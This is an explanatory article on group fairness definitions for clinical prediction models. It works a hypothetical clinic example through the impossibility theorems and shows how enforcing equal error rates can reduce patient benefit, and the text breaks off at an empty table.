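# Fairness, accuracy and patient benefit in clinical prediction models: the trade-offs and the choice of a fairness definition

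## Risk scores, thresholds and the competing definitions of group fairness

Clinical prediction models estimate the probability that a patient has a condition (diagnostic models) or will develop one within a given period (prognostic models). A diagnostic model might estimate the probability that a patient with chest pain has a blocked artery. SCORE2, a prognostic model that European doctors use, estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and has different versions for men and women and for four regions of Europe. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, cite an estimate that 65% of US hospitals were using tools based on prediction models in 2023.

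A model that does well on average can still do badly for some of the people it scores. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in analyses from the Netherlands, SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and for people of non-Dutch origin. Group fairness definitions are attempts to measure this problem. Each compares a statistic of the model's behavior between groups that differ in a sensitive attribute such as race, sex or age. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 distinct metrics in 42 papers, only 19 of them designed for health care. Many of the 63 are variations on a few ideas, but those ideas conflict mathematically, so better data or software will not generally reconcile them.

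### From patient data to a treatment decision

Developers build a model by fitting a function to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. The function turns the recorded facts about a patient (age, blood pressure, laboratory values, earlier diagnoses) into a risk score, a number between 0 and 1. The model is attribute-aware if the sensitive attribute is one of its inputs and attribute-blind if it is not.

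A score of 25% means that about a quarter of the people who resemble the patient on the model's variables have or will get the condition. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, stress that this is very different from a blood pressure reading. Nobody can measure risk in one person, because it exists only relative to a set of similar people. A model that defines similarity differently may give the same patient a very different score.

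A clinic usually acts on a risk score by setting a decision threshold *t* and testing, treating or enrolling everyone whose score is at or above it. Those patients are called "flagged". The right threshold depends on what is at stake. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, a 2023 study, used a threshold of only 5% because sensitivity is critical when watching for a returning cancer. About three quarters of the patients scored above it.

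The choice of threshold therefore implies how many needless treatments are as bad as one missed case. If five people each have a 20% risk, on average one is ill and four are not. If treating all five is only just worth it, then four needless treatments are as bad as one missed case, and 20% is the right threshold.

Suppose a clinic uses this threshold for a disease whose treatment is useful but unpleasant. Its model gives only three scores, 5%, 25% and 50%, and these are accurate in both groups the clinic serves.

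| Risk score | Group A: people | Group A: ill | Group B: people | Group B: ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 800 | 40 |
| 25% | 300 | 75 | 160 | 40 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |

Everybody with a risk score of 25% or 50% gets the treatment, and nobody with a score of 5% does. The rule looks even-handed because the decision doesn't depend on group membership.

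### Counting the mistakes

Crossing the decision with the truth gives four kinds of patient, and the table of their numbers is the confusion matrix. ("Well" here means free of the condition in question, or not about to develop it.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (ill, treated) | 175 | 60 |
| False negatives (ill, untreated) | 25 | 40 |
| False positives (well, treated) | 325 | 140 |
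| True negatives (well, untreated) | 475 | 760 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40.6% | 15.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 30% |

Prevalence, *p* in the formulas below, is the share of a group that has the condition. The true positive rate (TPR), which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of ill people whom the model flags, 175 of 200 in group A. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of well people whom it flags, 325 of 800 in group A. Some authors prefer the complements, the false negative rate (1 − TPR) and the specificity (1 − FPR). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are ill, 175 of 500 in group A.

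So an ill person in group A has an 87.5% chance of treatment, compared with 60% for an ill person in group B. A well person in group A is more than twice as likely as one in group B to be treated unnecessarily. An auditor who saw only these rates would probably conclude that something was wrong, but might disagree with a colleague about which group was harmed.

Overall accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here. The clinic's rule is correct for 65% of group A and 82% of group B, but treating nobody would be correct for 80% and 90%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, warns that when a condition is rare, a model that gives everyone the majority answer scores high on accuracy but has no clinical value.

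Two further measures describe the score itself and don't depend on a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) measures how well the model ranks people. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen well person. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.78 in group A and 0.73 in group B. Medical statisticians call this ranking ability "discrimination", which here does not mean unfair treatment.

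A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that among people with a score of 25%, a quarter are ill. *Calibration*, a 2019 article on medical prediction, describes this as a key aspect of performance that researchers often overlook. The AUROC does not measure it. Halving every score in the example, to 2.5%, 12.5% and 25%, would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But the clinic, still using its 20% threshold, would now treat only 200 people in group A, and 75 more ill people there would go without treatment. According to *Beyond AUC*, a 2026 guide for oncologists, a model with a high AUC, poor calibration and no net benefit over existing strategies is not ready for the clinic.

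Calibration has stricter and looser senses. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, lists four levels, from mean calibration, where only the average score has to match the average outcome, to strong calibration, where the scores must be right for every combination of patient characteristics. The example has the third level, "moderate" calibration, where the observed rate at each score equals that score. This is hard to check in practice, partly because a good model changes the outcomes it predicts. If doctors successfully treat the people it flags, fewer of those people fall ill, and, as Neher and Wolfson point out, the model can then appear to overestimate risk.

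### The definitions

In the formulas below, *Y* is 1 for a person who has the condition and 0 otherwise, *S* is the risk score, *D* is 1 if the model flags the person, and *G* is the group. P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1) means the probability of a flag among people who have the condition.

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, is the simplest of the definitions. The model must flag the same share of each group:

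P(*D* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *G* = B)

The clinic treats half of group A and a fifth of group B, so it falls far short of demographic parity. A perfect predictor would also fail, since it would treat 20% of one group and 10% of the other. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also objected that a decision maker could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, provided the percentages matched. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) applied the first objection to medicine in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*. An advantage of demographic parity is that it does not use the recorded outcome. If the records mostly show who managed to see a doctor, ignoring them has some appeal, and Matos and colleagues recommend metrics of this type when the labels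 may encode inequities in care.

Hardt and colleagues wanted a definition that a perfect predictor would always meet, and proposed equalized odds. Each group must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for *y* = 1 and for *y* = 0

Among people who are ill, and among people who are not, the chance of a flag should not depend on group. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only equal true positive rates, the condition for *y* = 1. The example fails both criteria because the true positive rates are 87.5% and 60%.

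Equal opportunity needs care when applied to medicine. Hardt and colleagues had loans in mind, where *Y* = 1 marks the people who would repay and a positive prediction is good news. In a clinic, *Y* = 1 normally marks disease, and which error harms the patient depends on whether the developers chose to predict disease or its absence. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a 2024 study, compared false negative rates for models that predicted a disease. It compared false positive rates for the label "No Finding", because a false positive there is a sick person classified as healthy.

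Predictive parity takes the doctor's point of view. With a flagged patient in the room, the doctor wants to know how likely it is that the flag is right, and the answer should not depend on the group:

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *G* = B)

This is equality of positive predictive values. The example misses it too, though not by much (35% against 30%).

Calibration within groups extends the same thought from the flag to the score. For every score *s*,

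P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = B) = *s*

The example meets this definition by construction. Some authors, including Chouldechova (2017) in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, require only the first equality, so a score of *s* must correspond to the same risk in each group, but that risk need not be *s*. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that a score equal to one minus the true risk would meet this looser definition, although it ranks patients in exactly the reverse order of risk.

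Of these properties, calibration within groups is most directly linked to treatment. If a model underestimates risk in one group, a fixed threshold will leave members of that group untreated at levels of risk where others get care. But calibration alone is a weak guarantee, because a calibrated score can still discriminate by leaving out information. Suppose the clinic ignored everything except group membership and gave everybody in group A a score of 20% and everybody in group B a score of 10%. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated. At the 20% threshold, all 1,000 people in group A would get the treatment and nobody in group B would, not even the 20 ill people whom the better model had put at 50%. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point with a bank that scores applicants only by their zip code, which is close to the old and illegal practice of redlining.

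All the definitions so far are parity definitions, in that they require two numbers to be equal without any interest in whether the numbers are good. Minimax fairness drops the equality. Let *e*(A, *h*) be the average error that a model *h* makes in group A, and likewise for B. The minimax model is the one that makes the larger of the two as small as possible:

*h*\* = the model *h* that minimizes max{ *e*(A, *h*), *e*(B, *h*) }

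Minimax fairness chooses, from the available models, the one whose worst group error is lowest. Diana, Gill and colleagues, in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), credit the idea, for classification, to Martinez and colleagues' *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020). Its main attraction is that every group does at least as well as it would under any model that equalizes error across groups. If such a model gives every group an error of *g*, its worst group error is also *g*, so no group can have an error above *g* under the minimax model. If some group's error is below *g* under minimax, then equalizing errors had raised that group's error without benefiting any other group.

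Diana and colleagues find such a model through a game between a "regulator" and a "learner". The regulator first weights the groups by size. In each of many rounds, the learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error, and the regulator then raises the weight of the groups for which that model did worst. The final predictor uses a model chosen at random from all the rounds. The groups may overlap, so the procedure can protect, say, Black women as well as women and Black patients, and the finished model does not need the sensitive attribute as an input. Minimax fairness becomes trivial if only false positives count as errors, because a model that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

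Diana and colleagues also offer a relaxed form, which sets the largest error tolerable for any group and then chooses the model with the lowest overall error among those that keep every group within that limit. The limit can also be expressed as a minimum rate, such as a sensitivity of at least 90% in every group. Matos and colleagues report in their review that some researchers prefer this kind of minimum to parity, accepting that performance will vary between groups.

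### Why one rule produces unequal rates

The clinic used one accurate score and one threshold, and still failed every parity definition except calibration. The first table shows why. Of the 200 ill people in group A, half have a score of 50% and only 25 have a score of 5%, while 40 of the 100 ill people in group B have a score of 5%. In both groups, ill people with a score of 25% are treated and those with a score of 5% are not. But the model detects little sign of illness in a larger share of group B's ill people.

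The other rates work the same way. The positive predictive value of a calibrated model is the average score of the people it flags. In group A, the model flags 300 people at 25% and 200 at 50%, so the average is 35%. In group B, the flagged people at 25% outnumber those at 50% by four to one, so the average is 30%. A score that is calibrated within groups can therefore fail predictive parity at a given threshold, even though, as Chouldechova notes, the two conditions look very similar.

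Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The fairness of a decision rule depends on how it treats people close to the threshold, but error rates average over everybody on one side of the threshold, most of whom are nowhere near it. The idea comes from attempts to detect prejudice in human decisions. Under the "outcome test" proposed by the economist Gary Becker, if loans to minority applicants are repaid more often than loans to white applicants, the bank has presumably been holding minority applicants to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows with a small example how the test can mislead. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and police officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their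 searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and their searches of black drivers 50% of the time. By the outcome test, the officers appear to search black drivers on weaker evidence, even though they applied the same 10% threshold to everyone.

The outcome test can make a worse error than a false alarm by pointing to the wrong group as the victim of discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with identical search and success rates. In both, police search 71% of the first group and 64% of the second, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In one situation, officers discriminate against the first group by setting a lower threshold for searching its members. In the other, they set a lower threshold for the second group. Simoiu and colleagues trace the early detailed discussion of the problem to the legal scholar Ian Ayres in 2002, and *A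 Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) still describes the outcome test as one of the most popular methods for detecting discrimination.

Sensitivity and false positive rates can differ between groups even when prevalence, the most obvious source of the difference, is the same. Suppose group A still has 200 ill people in 1,000, but the model's inputs are less informative about its members, so that 300 people have a score of 5%, 660 a score of 25% and 40 a score of 50%. The scores are still calibrated and the threshold is unchanged, but sensitivity rises to 92.5% and the false positive rate rises from 40.6% to 64.4%. At a given threshold, both rates depend on the whole distribution of risk within the group, including its spread as well as its average.

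A serious objection is that if the spread depends on how much information the model has about a group, a gap in error rates might be a symptom of neglect. Perhaps the developers collected worse data on group B. Hardt and colleagues argue along these lines that equalized odds creates a good incentive, because requiring the rates to match puts the burden of poor prediction on the decision maker, who can reduce it by gathering better information. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that error rates are a poor way to detect such neglect. In data on criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, they found that predictions of violent reoffending had a much higher false positive rate for black than for white defendants, although the AUC was about the same, and slightly higher for black defendants (0.76 against 0.75). They seem to be right that a gap in false positive rates can open with no gap in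 information. But their argument doesn't show that the information is equally good in any particular hospital, so somebody has to check that separately.

Clinical models therefore normally violate some of these fairness definitions. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), Pfohl, Xu and colleagues consider a model fit only to predict as well as possible, with inputs that carry information about the sensitive attribute. They expect it to be calibrated in each group, but to violate equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity whenever prevalence or the distribution of scores differs between the groups. Such violations would probably surprise nobody if groups A and B were older and younger patients.

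### Two impossibility results

The conflict between the definitions came to public attention in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high-risk label was right equally often for both groups. The data supported both ProPublica's finding that the tool violated equalized odds and Northpointe's defense that it satisfied predictive parity.

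Chouldechova showed that they could hardly have been otherwise. Her argument needs only the definitions of the rates. In a group with prevalence *p*, the true positives make up a share *p* × TPR of everybody, and the false positives a share (1 − *p*) × FPR. Among the flagged, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, simply because PPV is the true share. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal gives

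(1 − *p*) × FPR / (*p* × TPR) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and, after rearranging,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, the right-hand side is 0.20/0.80 × 0.65/0.35 × 0.875 = 0.406, which matches the 40.6% from the count.

The identity holds for any rule that flags people, however it was built. If two groups have the same PPV, below 100%, but different prevalence, their ratios of FPR to TPR must differ, so the groups cannot match on both rates. For example, if group B has the same PPV (35%) and TPR (87.5%) as group A, its FPR must be 18.1%, less than half of group A's, because the odds of illness are 1 to 9 in group B and 1 to 4 in group A. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and TPR, that difference alone would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

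Paulus and Kent illustrate the same conflict with a medical test. In a group where 20% have the outcome, a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a PPV of 50%, and about 6% of people who test negative have the outcome. In a group where 30% have the outcome, the same error rates give roughly 63% and 10%, so the same test result implies a different risk in each group. To bring the second group's figures back to 50% and 6%, sensitivity would have to rise to about 90%, and the false positive rate would nearly double, from 20% to around 39%.

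Thresholds might seem to be the culprit, since a threshold throws away so much of what the score contains. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed off that escape. They considered scores directly and asked for three properties:

1. Calibration within groups.
2. Balance for the negative class: well people have the same average score in each group.
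3. Balance for the positive class: ill people have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions are the equivalent of equalized odds for scores rather than flags. The clinic's example violates both. The average score among ill people is 35% in group A and 22% in group B, and among well people it is 16.3% in group A and 8.7% in group B.

Their theorem states that a score can have all three properties only if the groups have equal prevalence or if prediction is perfect, meaning that the available data show with certainty who is ill. It applies to both attribute-aware and attribute-blind scores, whether an algorithm or a doctor assigns them.

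The proof is short enough to sketch. Take a group of *N* people of whom *m* are ill. If the scores are calibrated, the people with a given score have scores that add up to the number of ill people among them. Adding over all the scores, the group's total must be *m*. Now let *x* be the average score of the well and *y* the average score of the ill. The total is also (*N* − *m*)*x* + *my*, so

(*N* − *m*)*x* + *my* = *m*

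The balance conditions require the same *x* and the same *y* in both groups. For the clinic, that gives a pair of equations:

800*x* + 200*y* = 200

900*x* + 100*y* = 100

Dividing the first equation by 200 and the second by 100 gives 4*x* + *y* = 1 and 9*x* + *y* = 1. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every well person would need a score of zero and every ill person a score of 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the prevalence were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

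Neither exception helps much. Clinicians use risk scores because they cannot predict perfectly, and equal prevalence makes it possible to meet all three conditions but does not guarantee it. When prevalence is equal, giving everybody the same score always meets them, but Kleinberg and colleagues concede that such a score is not very informative. The variation on group A above shows that two groups with equal prevalence and calibrated scores can still have very different error rates. A second theorem establishes that a score can meet the three conditions approximately only if the groups have approximately equal prevalence or the prediction is approximately perfect. Demographic parity, in the sense of equal average scores for the two groups, is also incompatible with calibration when prevalence differs, because a calibrated score has to average 20% in group A and 10% in group B.

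Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these results. Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition to give up, and conclude that almost any way of assigning risk scores is open to a natural complaint of bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the theorems mostly show a conflict among criteria that were already flawed, and that a clinic or court should estimate risk as accurately as it can and treat equal risks equally. Their argument is strong for the clinic in the example, because it is difficult to point to a person in group B whom the rule treats worse than a person in group A with the same risk. It is weaker where the scores are wrong or where people are competing for something scarce.

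The theorems rule out combinations of definitions, but each definition can still be met on its own. Hardt and colleagues describe how to achieve equal opportunity or equalized odds with a finished score by giving the groups different thresholds, with some randomness where necessary. A clinic could therefore equalize sensitivity, but unless it treated everybody or nobody, it would have to treat some people with a 5% risk or withhold treatment from some people with a risk of 25% or more, and choose them by group.

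## How enforcing equal rates can make a model worse for every group

To equalize its error rates, the clinic has to change its decisions about particular patients, so the harm depends on how much benefit the original decisions provided. The clinic's 20% threshold implies that four needless treatments are as bad as one missed case, so a rule's net benefit is the number of true positives minus a quarter of the false positives. Per 1,000 people, the clinic's original rule has a net benefit of 175 − 325/4 = 93.75 in group A and 60 − 140/4 = 25 in group B.

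Sixteen people with a 25% risk include, on average, 4 who are ill and 12 who are well, so treating them adds 4 − 12/4 = 1 to the total benefit. Sixteen people with a 5% risk include, on average, 0.8 who are ill and 15.2 who are well, so treating them adds 0.8 − 15.2/4 = −3. The calculation is the same in both groups, so with these scores, treating everyone above 20% and no one below gives each group the most benefit possible. A parity constraint can therefore only reduce a group's benefit or leave it unchanged. Narrowing a gap by making one or both groups worse off while nobody gains is called leveling down.

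In their 2022 paper on net benefit, Pfohl and colleagues identify three ways that enforcing equal rates can make a model worse for every group. It can move the groups' decision thresholds away from the best threshold, make the scores miscalibrated, or produce a model that fits the data less well.

### Moving the thresholds

The simplest method, post-processing, changes how the clinic uses the model's scores without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues, for example, use a different threshold for each group and make some decisions at random. Analysts set these rules by estimating from past records how often patients with each score are ill in each group. To apply the rules to a new patient, the clinic needs only the patient's score and group.

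Suppose the clinic wants equal opportunity. It could raise B's sensitivity of 60% by treating people with a 5% score, lower A's 87.5% by not treating people with a 25% score, or do some of each. Raising B's sensitivity by one percentage point means treating one more ill person and 19 more well people at the 5% level, a net loss of 19/4 − 1 = 3.75. Lowering A's by one point means no longer treating two ill people and six well people at the 25% level, a net loss of 2 − 6/4 = 0.5.

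If the groups are equally large, adjusting only group A's treatment loses the least benefit overall. The clinic still treats everyone in A with a score of 50%, but only 80 of the 300 people with a score of 25%, chosen by lottery. A's sensitivity falls to 60% and its benefit falls from 93.75 to 80, while nothing changes for B.

The choice of which group to adjust depends on the groups' relative sizes, so the constraint can harm a minority it was meant to protect. If A is more than 7.5 times as large as B, adjusting B loses less total benefit than adjusting A. For every 1,000 members of B, the clinic would then treat 550 of the 800 people with a 5% score. B's sensitivity would rise to 87.5%, but its benefit would fall from 25 to about −78, which is far worse than treating nobody.

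The lottery is needed partly because there are only three scores. Hardt and colleagues show that, with a continuous range of scores, two fixed thresholds are enough for equal opportunity. Equalized odds may need randomness even then, because the false positive rates have to match as well.

Hardt and colleagues solve the equalized odds problem with the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. In the clinic, each group's curve has four corners joined by straight lines.

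| Who gets treatment | A: false positive rate | A: sensitivity | B: false positive rate | B: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Score of 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 2.2% | 20% |
| Score of 25% or 50% | 40.6% | 87.5% | 15.6% | 60% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The clinic can reach any point between two corners by choosing at random between two thresholds. It can also reach points below the curve by making worse decisions than it could, but it cannot reach points above it. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie on or below both curves. The best such points are on the lower curve, which is A's up to a false positive rate of 22.4%, where the curves cross, and B's after that.

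The best point on this lower line is the one with the highest total benefit across the two groups. With sensitivity *T* and false positive rate *F*, the benefit is 200*T* − 200*F* in A and 100*T* − 225*F* in B, or 300*T* − 425*F* in total. Moving right along the line increases this total only while *T* rises by more than 425/300, or about 1.42, points for every point of *F*. The line rises by 4 points for every point of *F* up to A's first corner, but by only 1.33 after it. The best rule is therefore at the corner, with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 12.5% in both groups.

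Group A's benefit falls to 100 − 100/4 = 75 and group B's to 50 − 112.5/4, or about 21.9. In A, 75 more ill people go untreated, and in B, 10 more do. The clinic also gives 225 fewer needless treatments in A and about 28 fewer in B, but this doesn't make up for the missed cases.

At a false positive rate of 12.5%, group B's curve reaches a sensitivity of 50.8%, slightly above group A's 50%, so the clinic has to make its decisions about B slightly worse on purpose to match the two groups' rates. It could do this by treating all 40 people with a score of 50%, about 119 of the 160 with a score of 25%, and 3 of the 800 with a score of 5%. Those 3 low-risk people would then get a treatment that isn't worth having, while about 41 people at five times their risk would get none.

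Other group sizes might move the best point, but both groups would still be worse off than under the original model. Each group's original point lies above the other group's curve, so no equalized odds rule can keep either point. If A were more than 1.375 times as large as B, for example, the best point would be where the curves cross, with a benefit of 81.6 in A and 12.8 in B.

### Distorting the scores

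Developers can also equalize rates by changing the scores and leaving the threshold alone. Suppose a training constraint makes the model give a score of 15% to the 300 people in group A whose risk is 25%. The clinic stops treating them, just as if it had raised A's threshold above 25%. This is arguably worse than openly changing the threshold, because doctors and patients see the wrong risk.

A clinic can reverse the damage if the model still ranks patients correctly. The calibration curve *c*(*s*) gives the share of patients with score *s* who are actually ill. As Pfohl and colleagues explain, the best threshold for a miscalibrated model is the score at which *c*(*s*) equals the right threshold for a calibrated model, here 20%. But a clinic that makes this correction separately in each group ends up treating the same patients as before, and the unequal rates return.

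A developer might try to keep the scores calibrated and equalize only one type of error across groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that this is sometimes possible, but only by withholding information. Their method picks members of the better-predicted group at random and replaces their scores with the group's average risk.

In the clinic, the average score among ill people is 35% in A and 22% in B. To bring A's average down to 22%, the clinic would have to ignore the records of 87% of group A and give each of those people a score of 20%, the group's prevalence. That score is exactly at the threshold, so the clinic would treat them all. A's benefit would fall from 93.75 to 12.5, and B would gain nothing.

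Pleiss and colleagues prove that, if the original model is the best available, no calibrated solution makes fewer errors than this one. Sometimes no solution exists. In the clinic, for example, healthy people have an average score of 16.3% in A and 8.7% in B. Even if the clinic gave everybody in B the uninformative score of 10%, the average for healthy people in B would still be below the 16.3% in A.

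Checking calibration doesn't reliably expose the loss either. According to *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a rule can be written as a cutoff on some calibrated score if, in every group, the average risk is at or above the cutoff among flagged people and below it among unflagged people. The equalized odds rule above meets both conditions. A developer could give 200 people in A a score of 50% and the other 800 a score of 12.5%, and give the treated and untreated people in B scores of 30.8% and 6.0%. These scores are calibrated, one 20% threshold applies to everyone, and both error rates match across the groups. An auditor who checked only those properties would miss that 300 of the 800 people scored at 12.5% have a 25% risk, which is above the threshold.

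### Discarding information during training

Methods that build the constraint into training can lose information in a similar way without anyone deciding which patients to lump together. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, use this general form:

minimize: average prediction loss + λ × *R*

The penalty *R* measures how far the model is from parity, and the developer chooses its weight λ. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, while a larger λ tends to bring the model closer to parity but worsen its predictions. For equalized odds, *R* compares the scores of ill people in each group with the scores of all ill people, and does the same for well people. One version compares only the average scores. A stricter version, distribution matching, uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero only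 if the distributions are identical. On hospital and insurance records, these penalties reduced performance within nearly every group.

Adversarial training uses a second model to reach the same goal. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) proposed training a predictor to estimate the outcome and an "adversary" to guess the person's group from that prediction. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome, so the prediction helps it only if it contains information about the group that the outcome doesn't. Each training step adjusts the predictor to reduce its own error, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would help the adversary, and adds a further adjustment that makes the adversary's guesses worse. If a strong enough adversary still can't guess the group better than it could from the outcome alone, the predictions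 satisfy equalized odds.

The same paper illustrates the effect with a toy example whose inputs are group membership *r* (0 or 1) and a noisy measurement *u*, which tends to be higher in group 1. An ordinary model's score rises with 0.7*u* + 0.7*r*. After adversarial training for demographic parity, the score rises with 0.6*u* − 0.6*r*. The model still uses group membership, but now to cancel the group information in *u*.

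Zhang and colleagues report that their method came very close to equalized odds on census income data without losing much accuracy. The loss depends on how far apart the groups' ROC curves are. If scores satisfy equalized odds at every threshold, both groups must have the same ROC curve, and it can't rise above the lower of the two original curves at any point. For the clinic, the area under this lower boundary is 0.72, compared with 0.78 under group A's original curve and 0.73 under group B's. Because the original curves cross, the shared score ranks patients less accurately in both groups.

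A perfect predictor would escape this problem, but not the cost of demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in prevalence:

error in A + error in B ≥ |*p*(A) − *p*(B)|

The clinic has 100 more ill people in group A than in group B, so if it flags the same number in each group, it must misclassify at least 100 people in total, even if it knows exactly who is ill. The bound applies to every algorithm, including adversarial methods that try to remove all information about group membership from the data before predicting.

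### The best constrained rule when the group is known

Poor results from one training method might be the fault of that method. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, avoid this difficulty by comparing the best possible rule without a constraint to the best possible rule with one. Their results therefore don't depend on the algorithm or the size of the sample. They consider demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, one at a time. For a patient with risk *r* and an original threshold *t*, the best constrained rule always has the same form:

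flag the patient if *r* > *t* + λ\* × ν

The correction ν depends on the definition and on what the clinic knows about the patient. The developer chooses the λ in the training penalty, but the multiplier λ\* takes the value that makes the gap just small enough, or zero if the original rule already complies. Yang and colleagues take this form from earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Menon and Williamson that *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) also credits.

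When the rule may use the sensitive attribute, ν is positive for one group and negative for the other. The threshold therefore rises for the group with the higher rate, which Yang and colleagues call the advantaged group, and falls for the other. For equal opportunity in the clinic, ν is *r* divided by the share of all patients who are ill members of A, or minus *r* divided by the corresponding share for B. With equally large groups these shares are 10% and 5%, and λ\* turns out to be 0.02:

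- Group A: *r* > 0.20 + 0.02*r*/0.10, which means *r* > 25%.
- Group B: *r* > 0.20 − 0.02*r*/0.05, which means *r* > 14.3%.

This is the same solution as before. A's threshold is exactly 25%, so the clinic needs a lottery among the people in A with that score. B's threshold also falls, but nobody in B has a score between 14.3% and 20%, so no decisions in B change.

Yang and colleagues prove that, when the group is known, a single fairness constraint never lowers the targeted rate in the disadvantaged group or raises it in the advantaged group, and that tightening the constraint never makes either shift smaller. They describe this as an improvement for the disadvantaged group. The theorem doesn't cover equalized odds, which imposes two constraints at once, so it doesn't contradict the clinic's experience, where sensitivity fell in both groups under equalized odds.

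A more important difference is that the theorem is about rates, and a higher rate is not always a benefit. Suppose 40 people in B had a 15% risk. B's new threshold of 14.3% would bring them into treatment and raise B's sensitivity by about six points. But only 6 of them would be ill and 34 would be well, so the change in benefit is 6 − 34/4 = −2.5. The 20% threshold was already the best for B, so any move that changes who is treated makes B worse off. When scores are continuous and there are patients near both thresholds, even a single constraint normally harms both groups.

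A borrower may welcome a loan that the bank expects to lose money on, so counting approvals as benefits makes some sense in lending. In the clinic, the threshold already reflects the treatment's value to the patient. Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They prove that the positive predictive value cannot rise in the disadvantaged group, and warn that approving unqualified people can harm those people. Their terms also fit medicine poorly when the false positive rate is equalized, because the "advantaged" group is then the one that gets more needless treatment.

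### The best constrained rule when the group is unknown

The outlook is worse if the rule may not use the sensitive attribute. A developer can still use group labels in training, but the finished rule has to treat patients with the same inputs alike. The correction ν therefore depends on which group a patient resembles. The threshold rises for patients whose inputs are typical of the advantaged group and falls for those whose inputs are typical of the disadvantaged group. Yang and colleagues call people who resemble the group they don't belong to "masked" candidates. A correction aimed at one group also affects members of the other group who resemble it.

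Suppose the clinic sees only the risk score and still wants equal opportunity. Half of A's ill patients have a score of 50%, but only a fifth of B's do, so withdrawing treatment from everybody with that score would narrow the gap in sensitivity by 30 percentage points. The gap is 27.5 points, so the clinic can close it by turning away eleven of every twelve patients with a score of 50%. Withdrawing treatment at the 25% level would not help, because 37.5% of A's ill patients and 40% of B's have that score. The only other way to close the gap is to treat everybody, which would lose about three times as much patient benefit.

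The best rule is therefore to treat everyone with a 25% risk and almost nobody with a 50% risk. Sensitivity falls to 41.7% in both groups. The 40 people in B with a score of 50% are masked candidates, because high scores are more typical of A. About 37 of them lose their treatment, although B had the lower sensitivity to begin with.

Under equalized odds, the clinic cannot use the score to decide whom to treat. It can set only the chance of treatment at each of the three scores, and equalized odds holds only if all three chances are the same. Treating everybody has a benefit of 0 in group A and −125 in group B, so the best option is to treat nobody.

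| Rule | Sensitivity, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Benefit per 1,000, A | Benefit per 1,000, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
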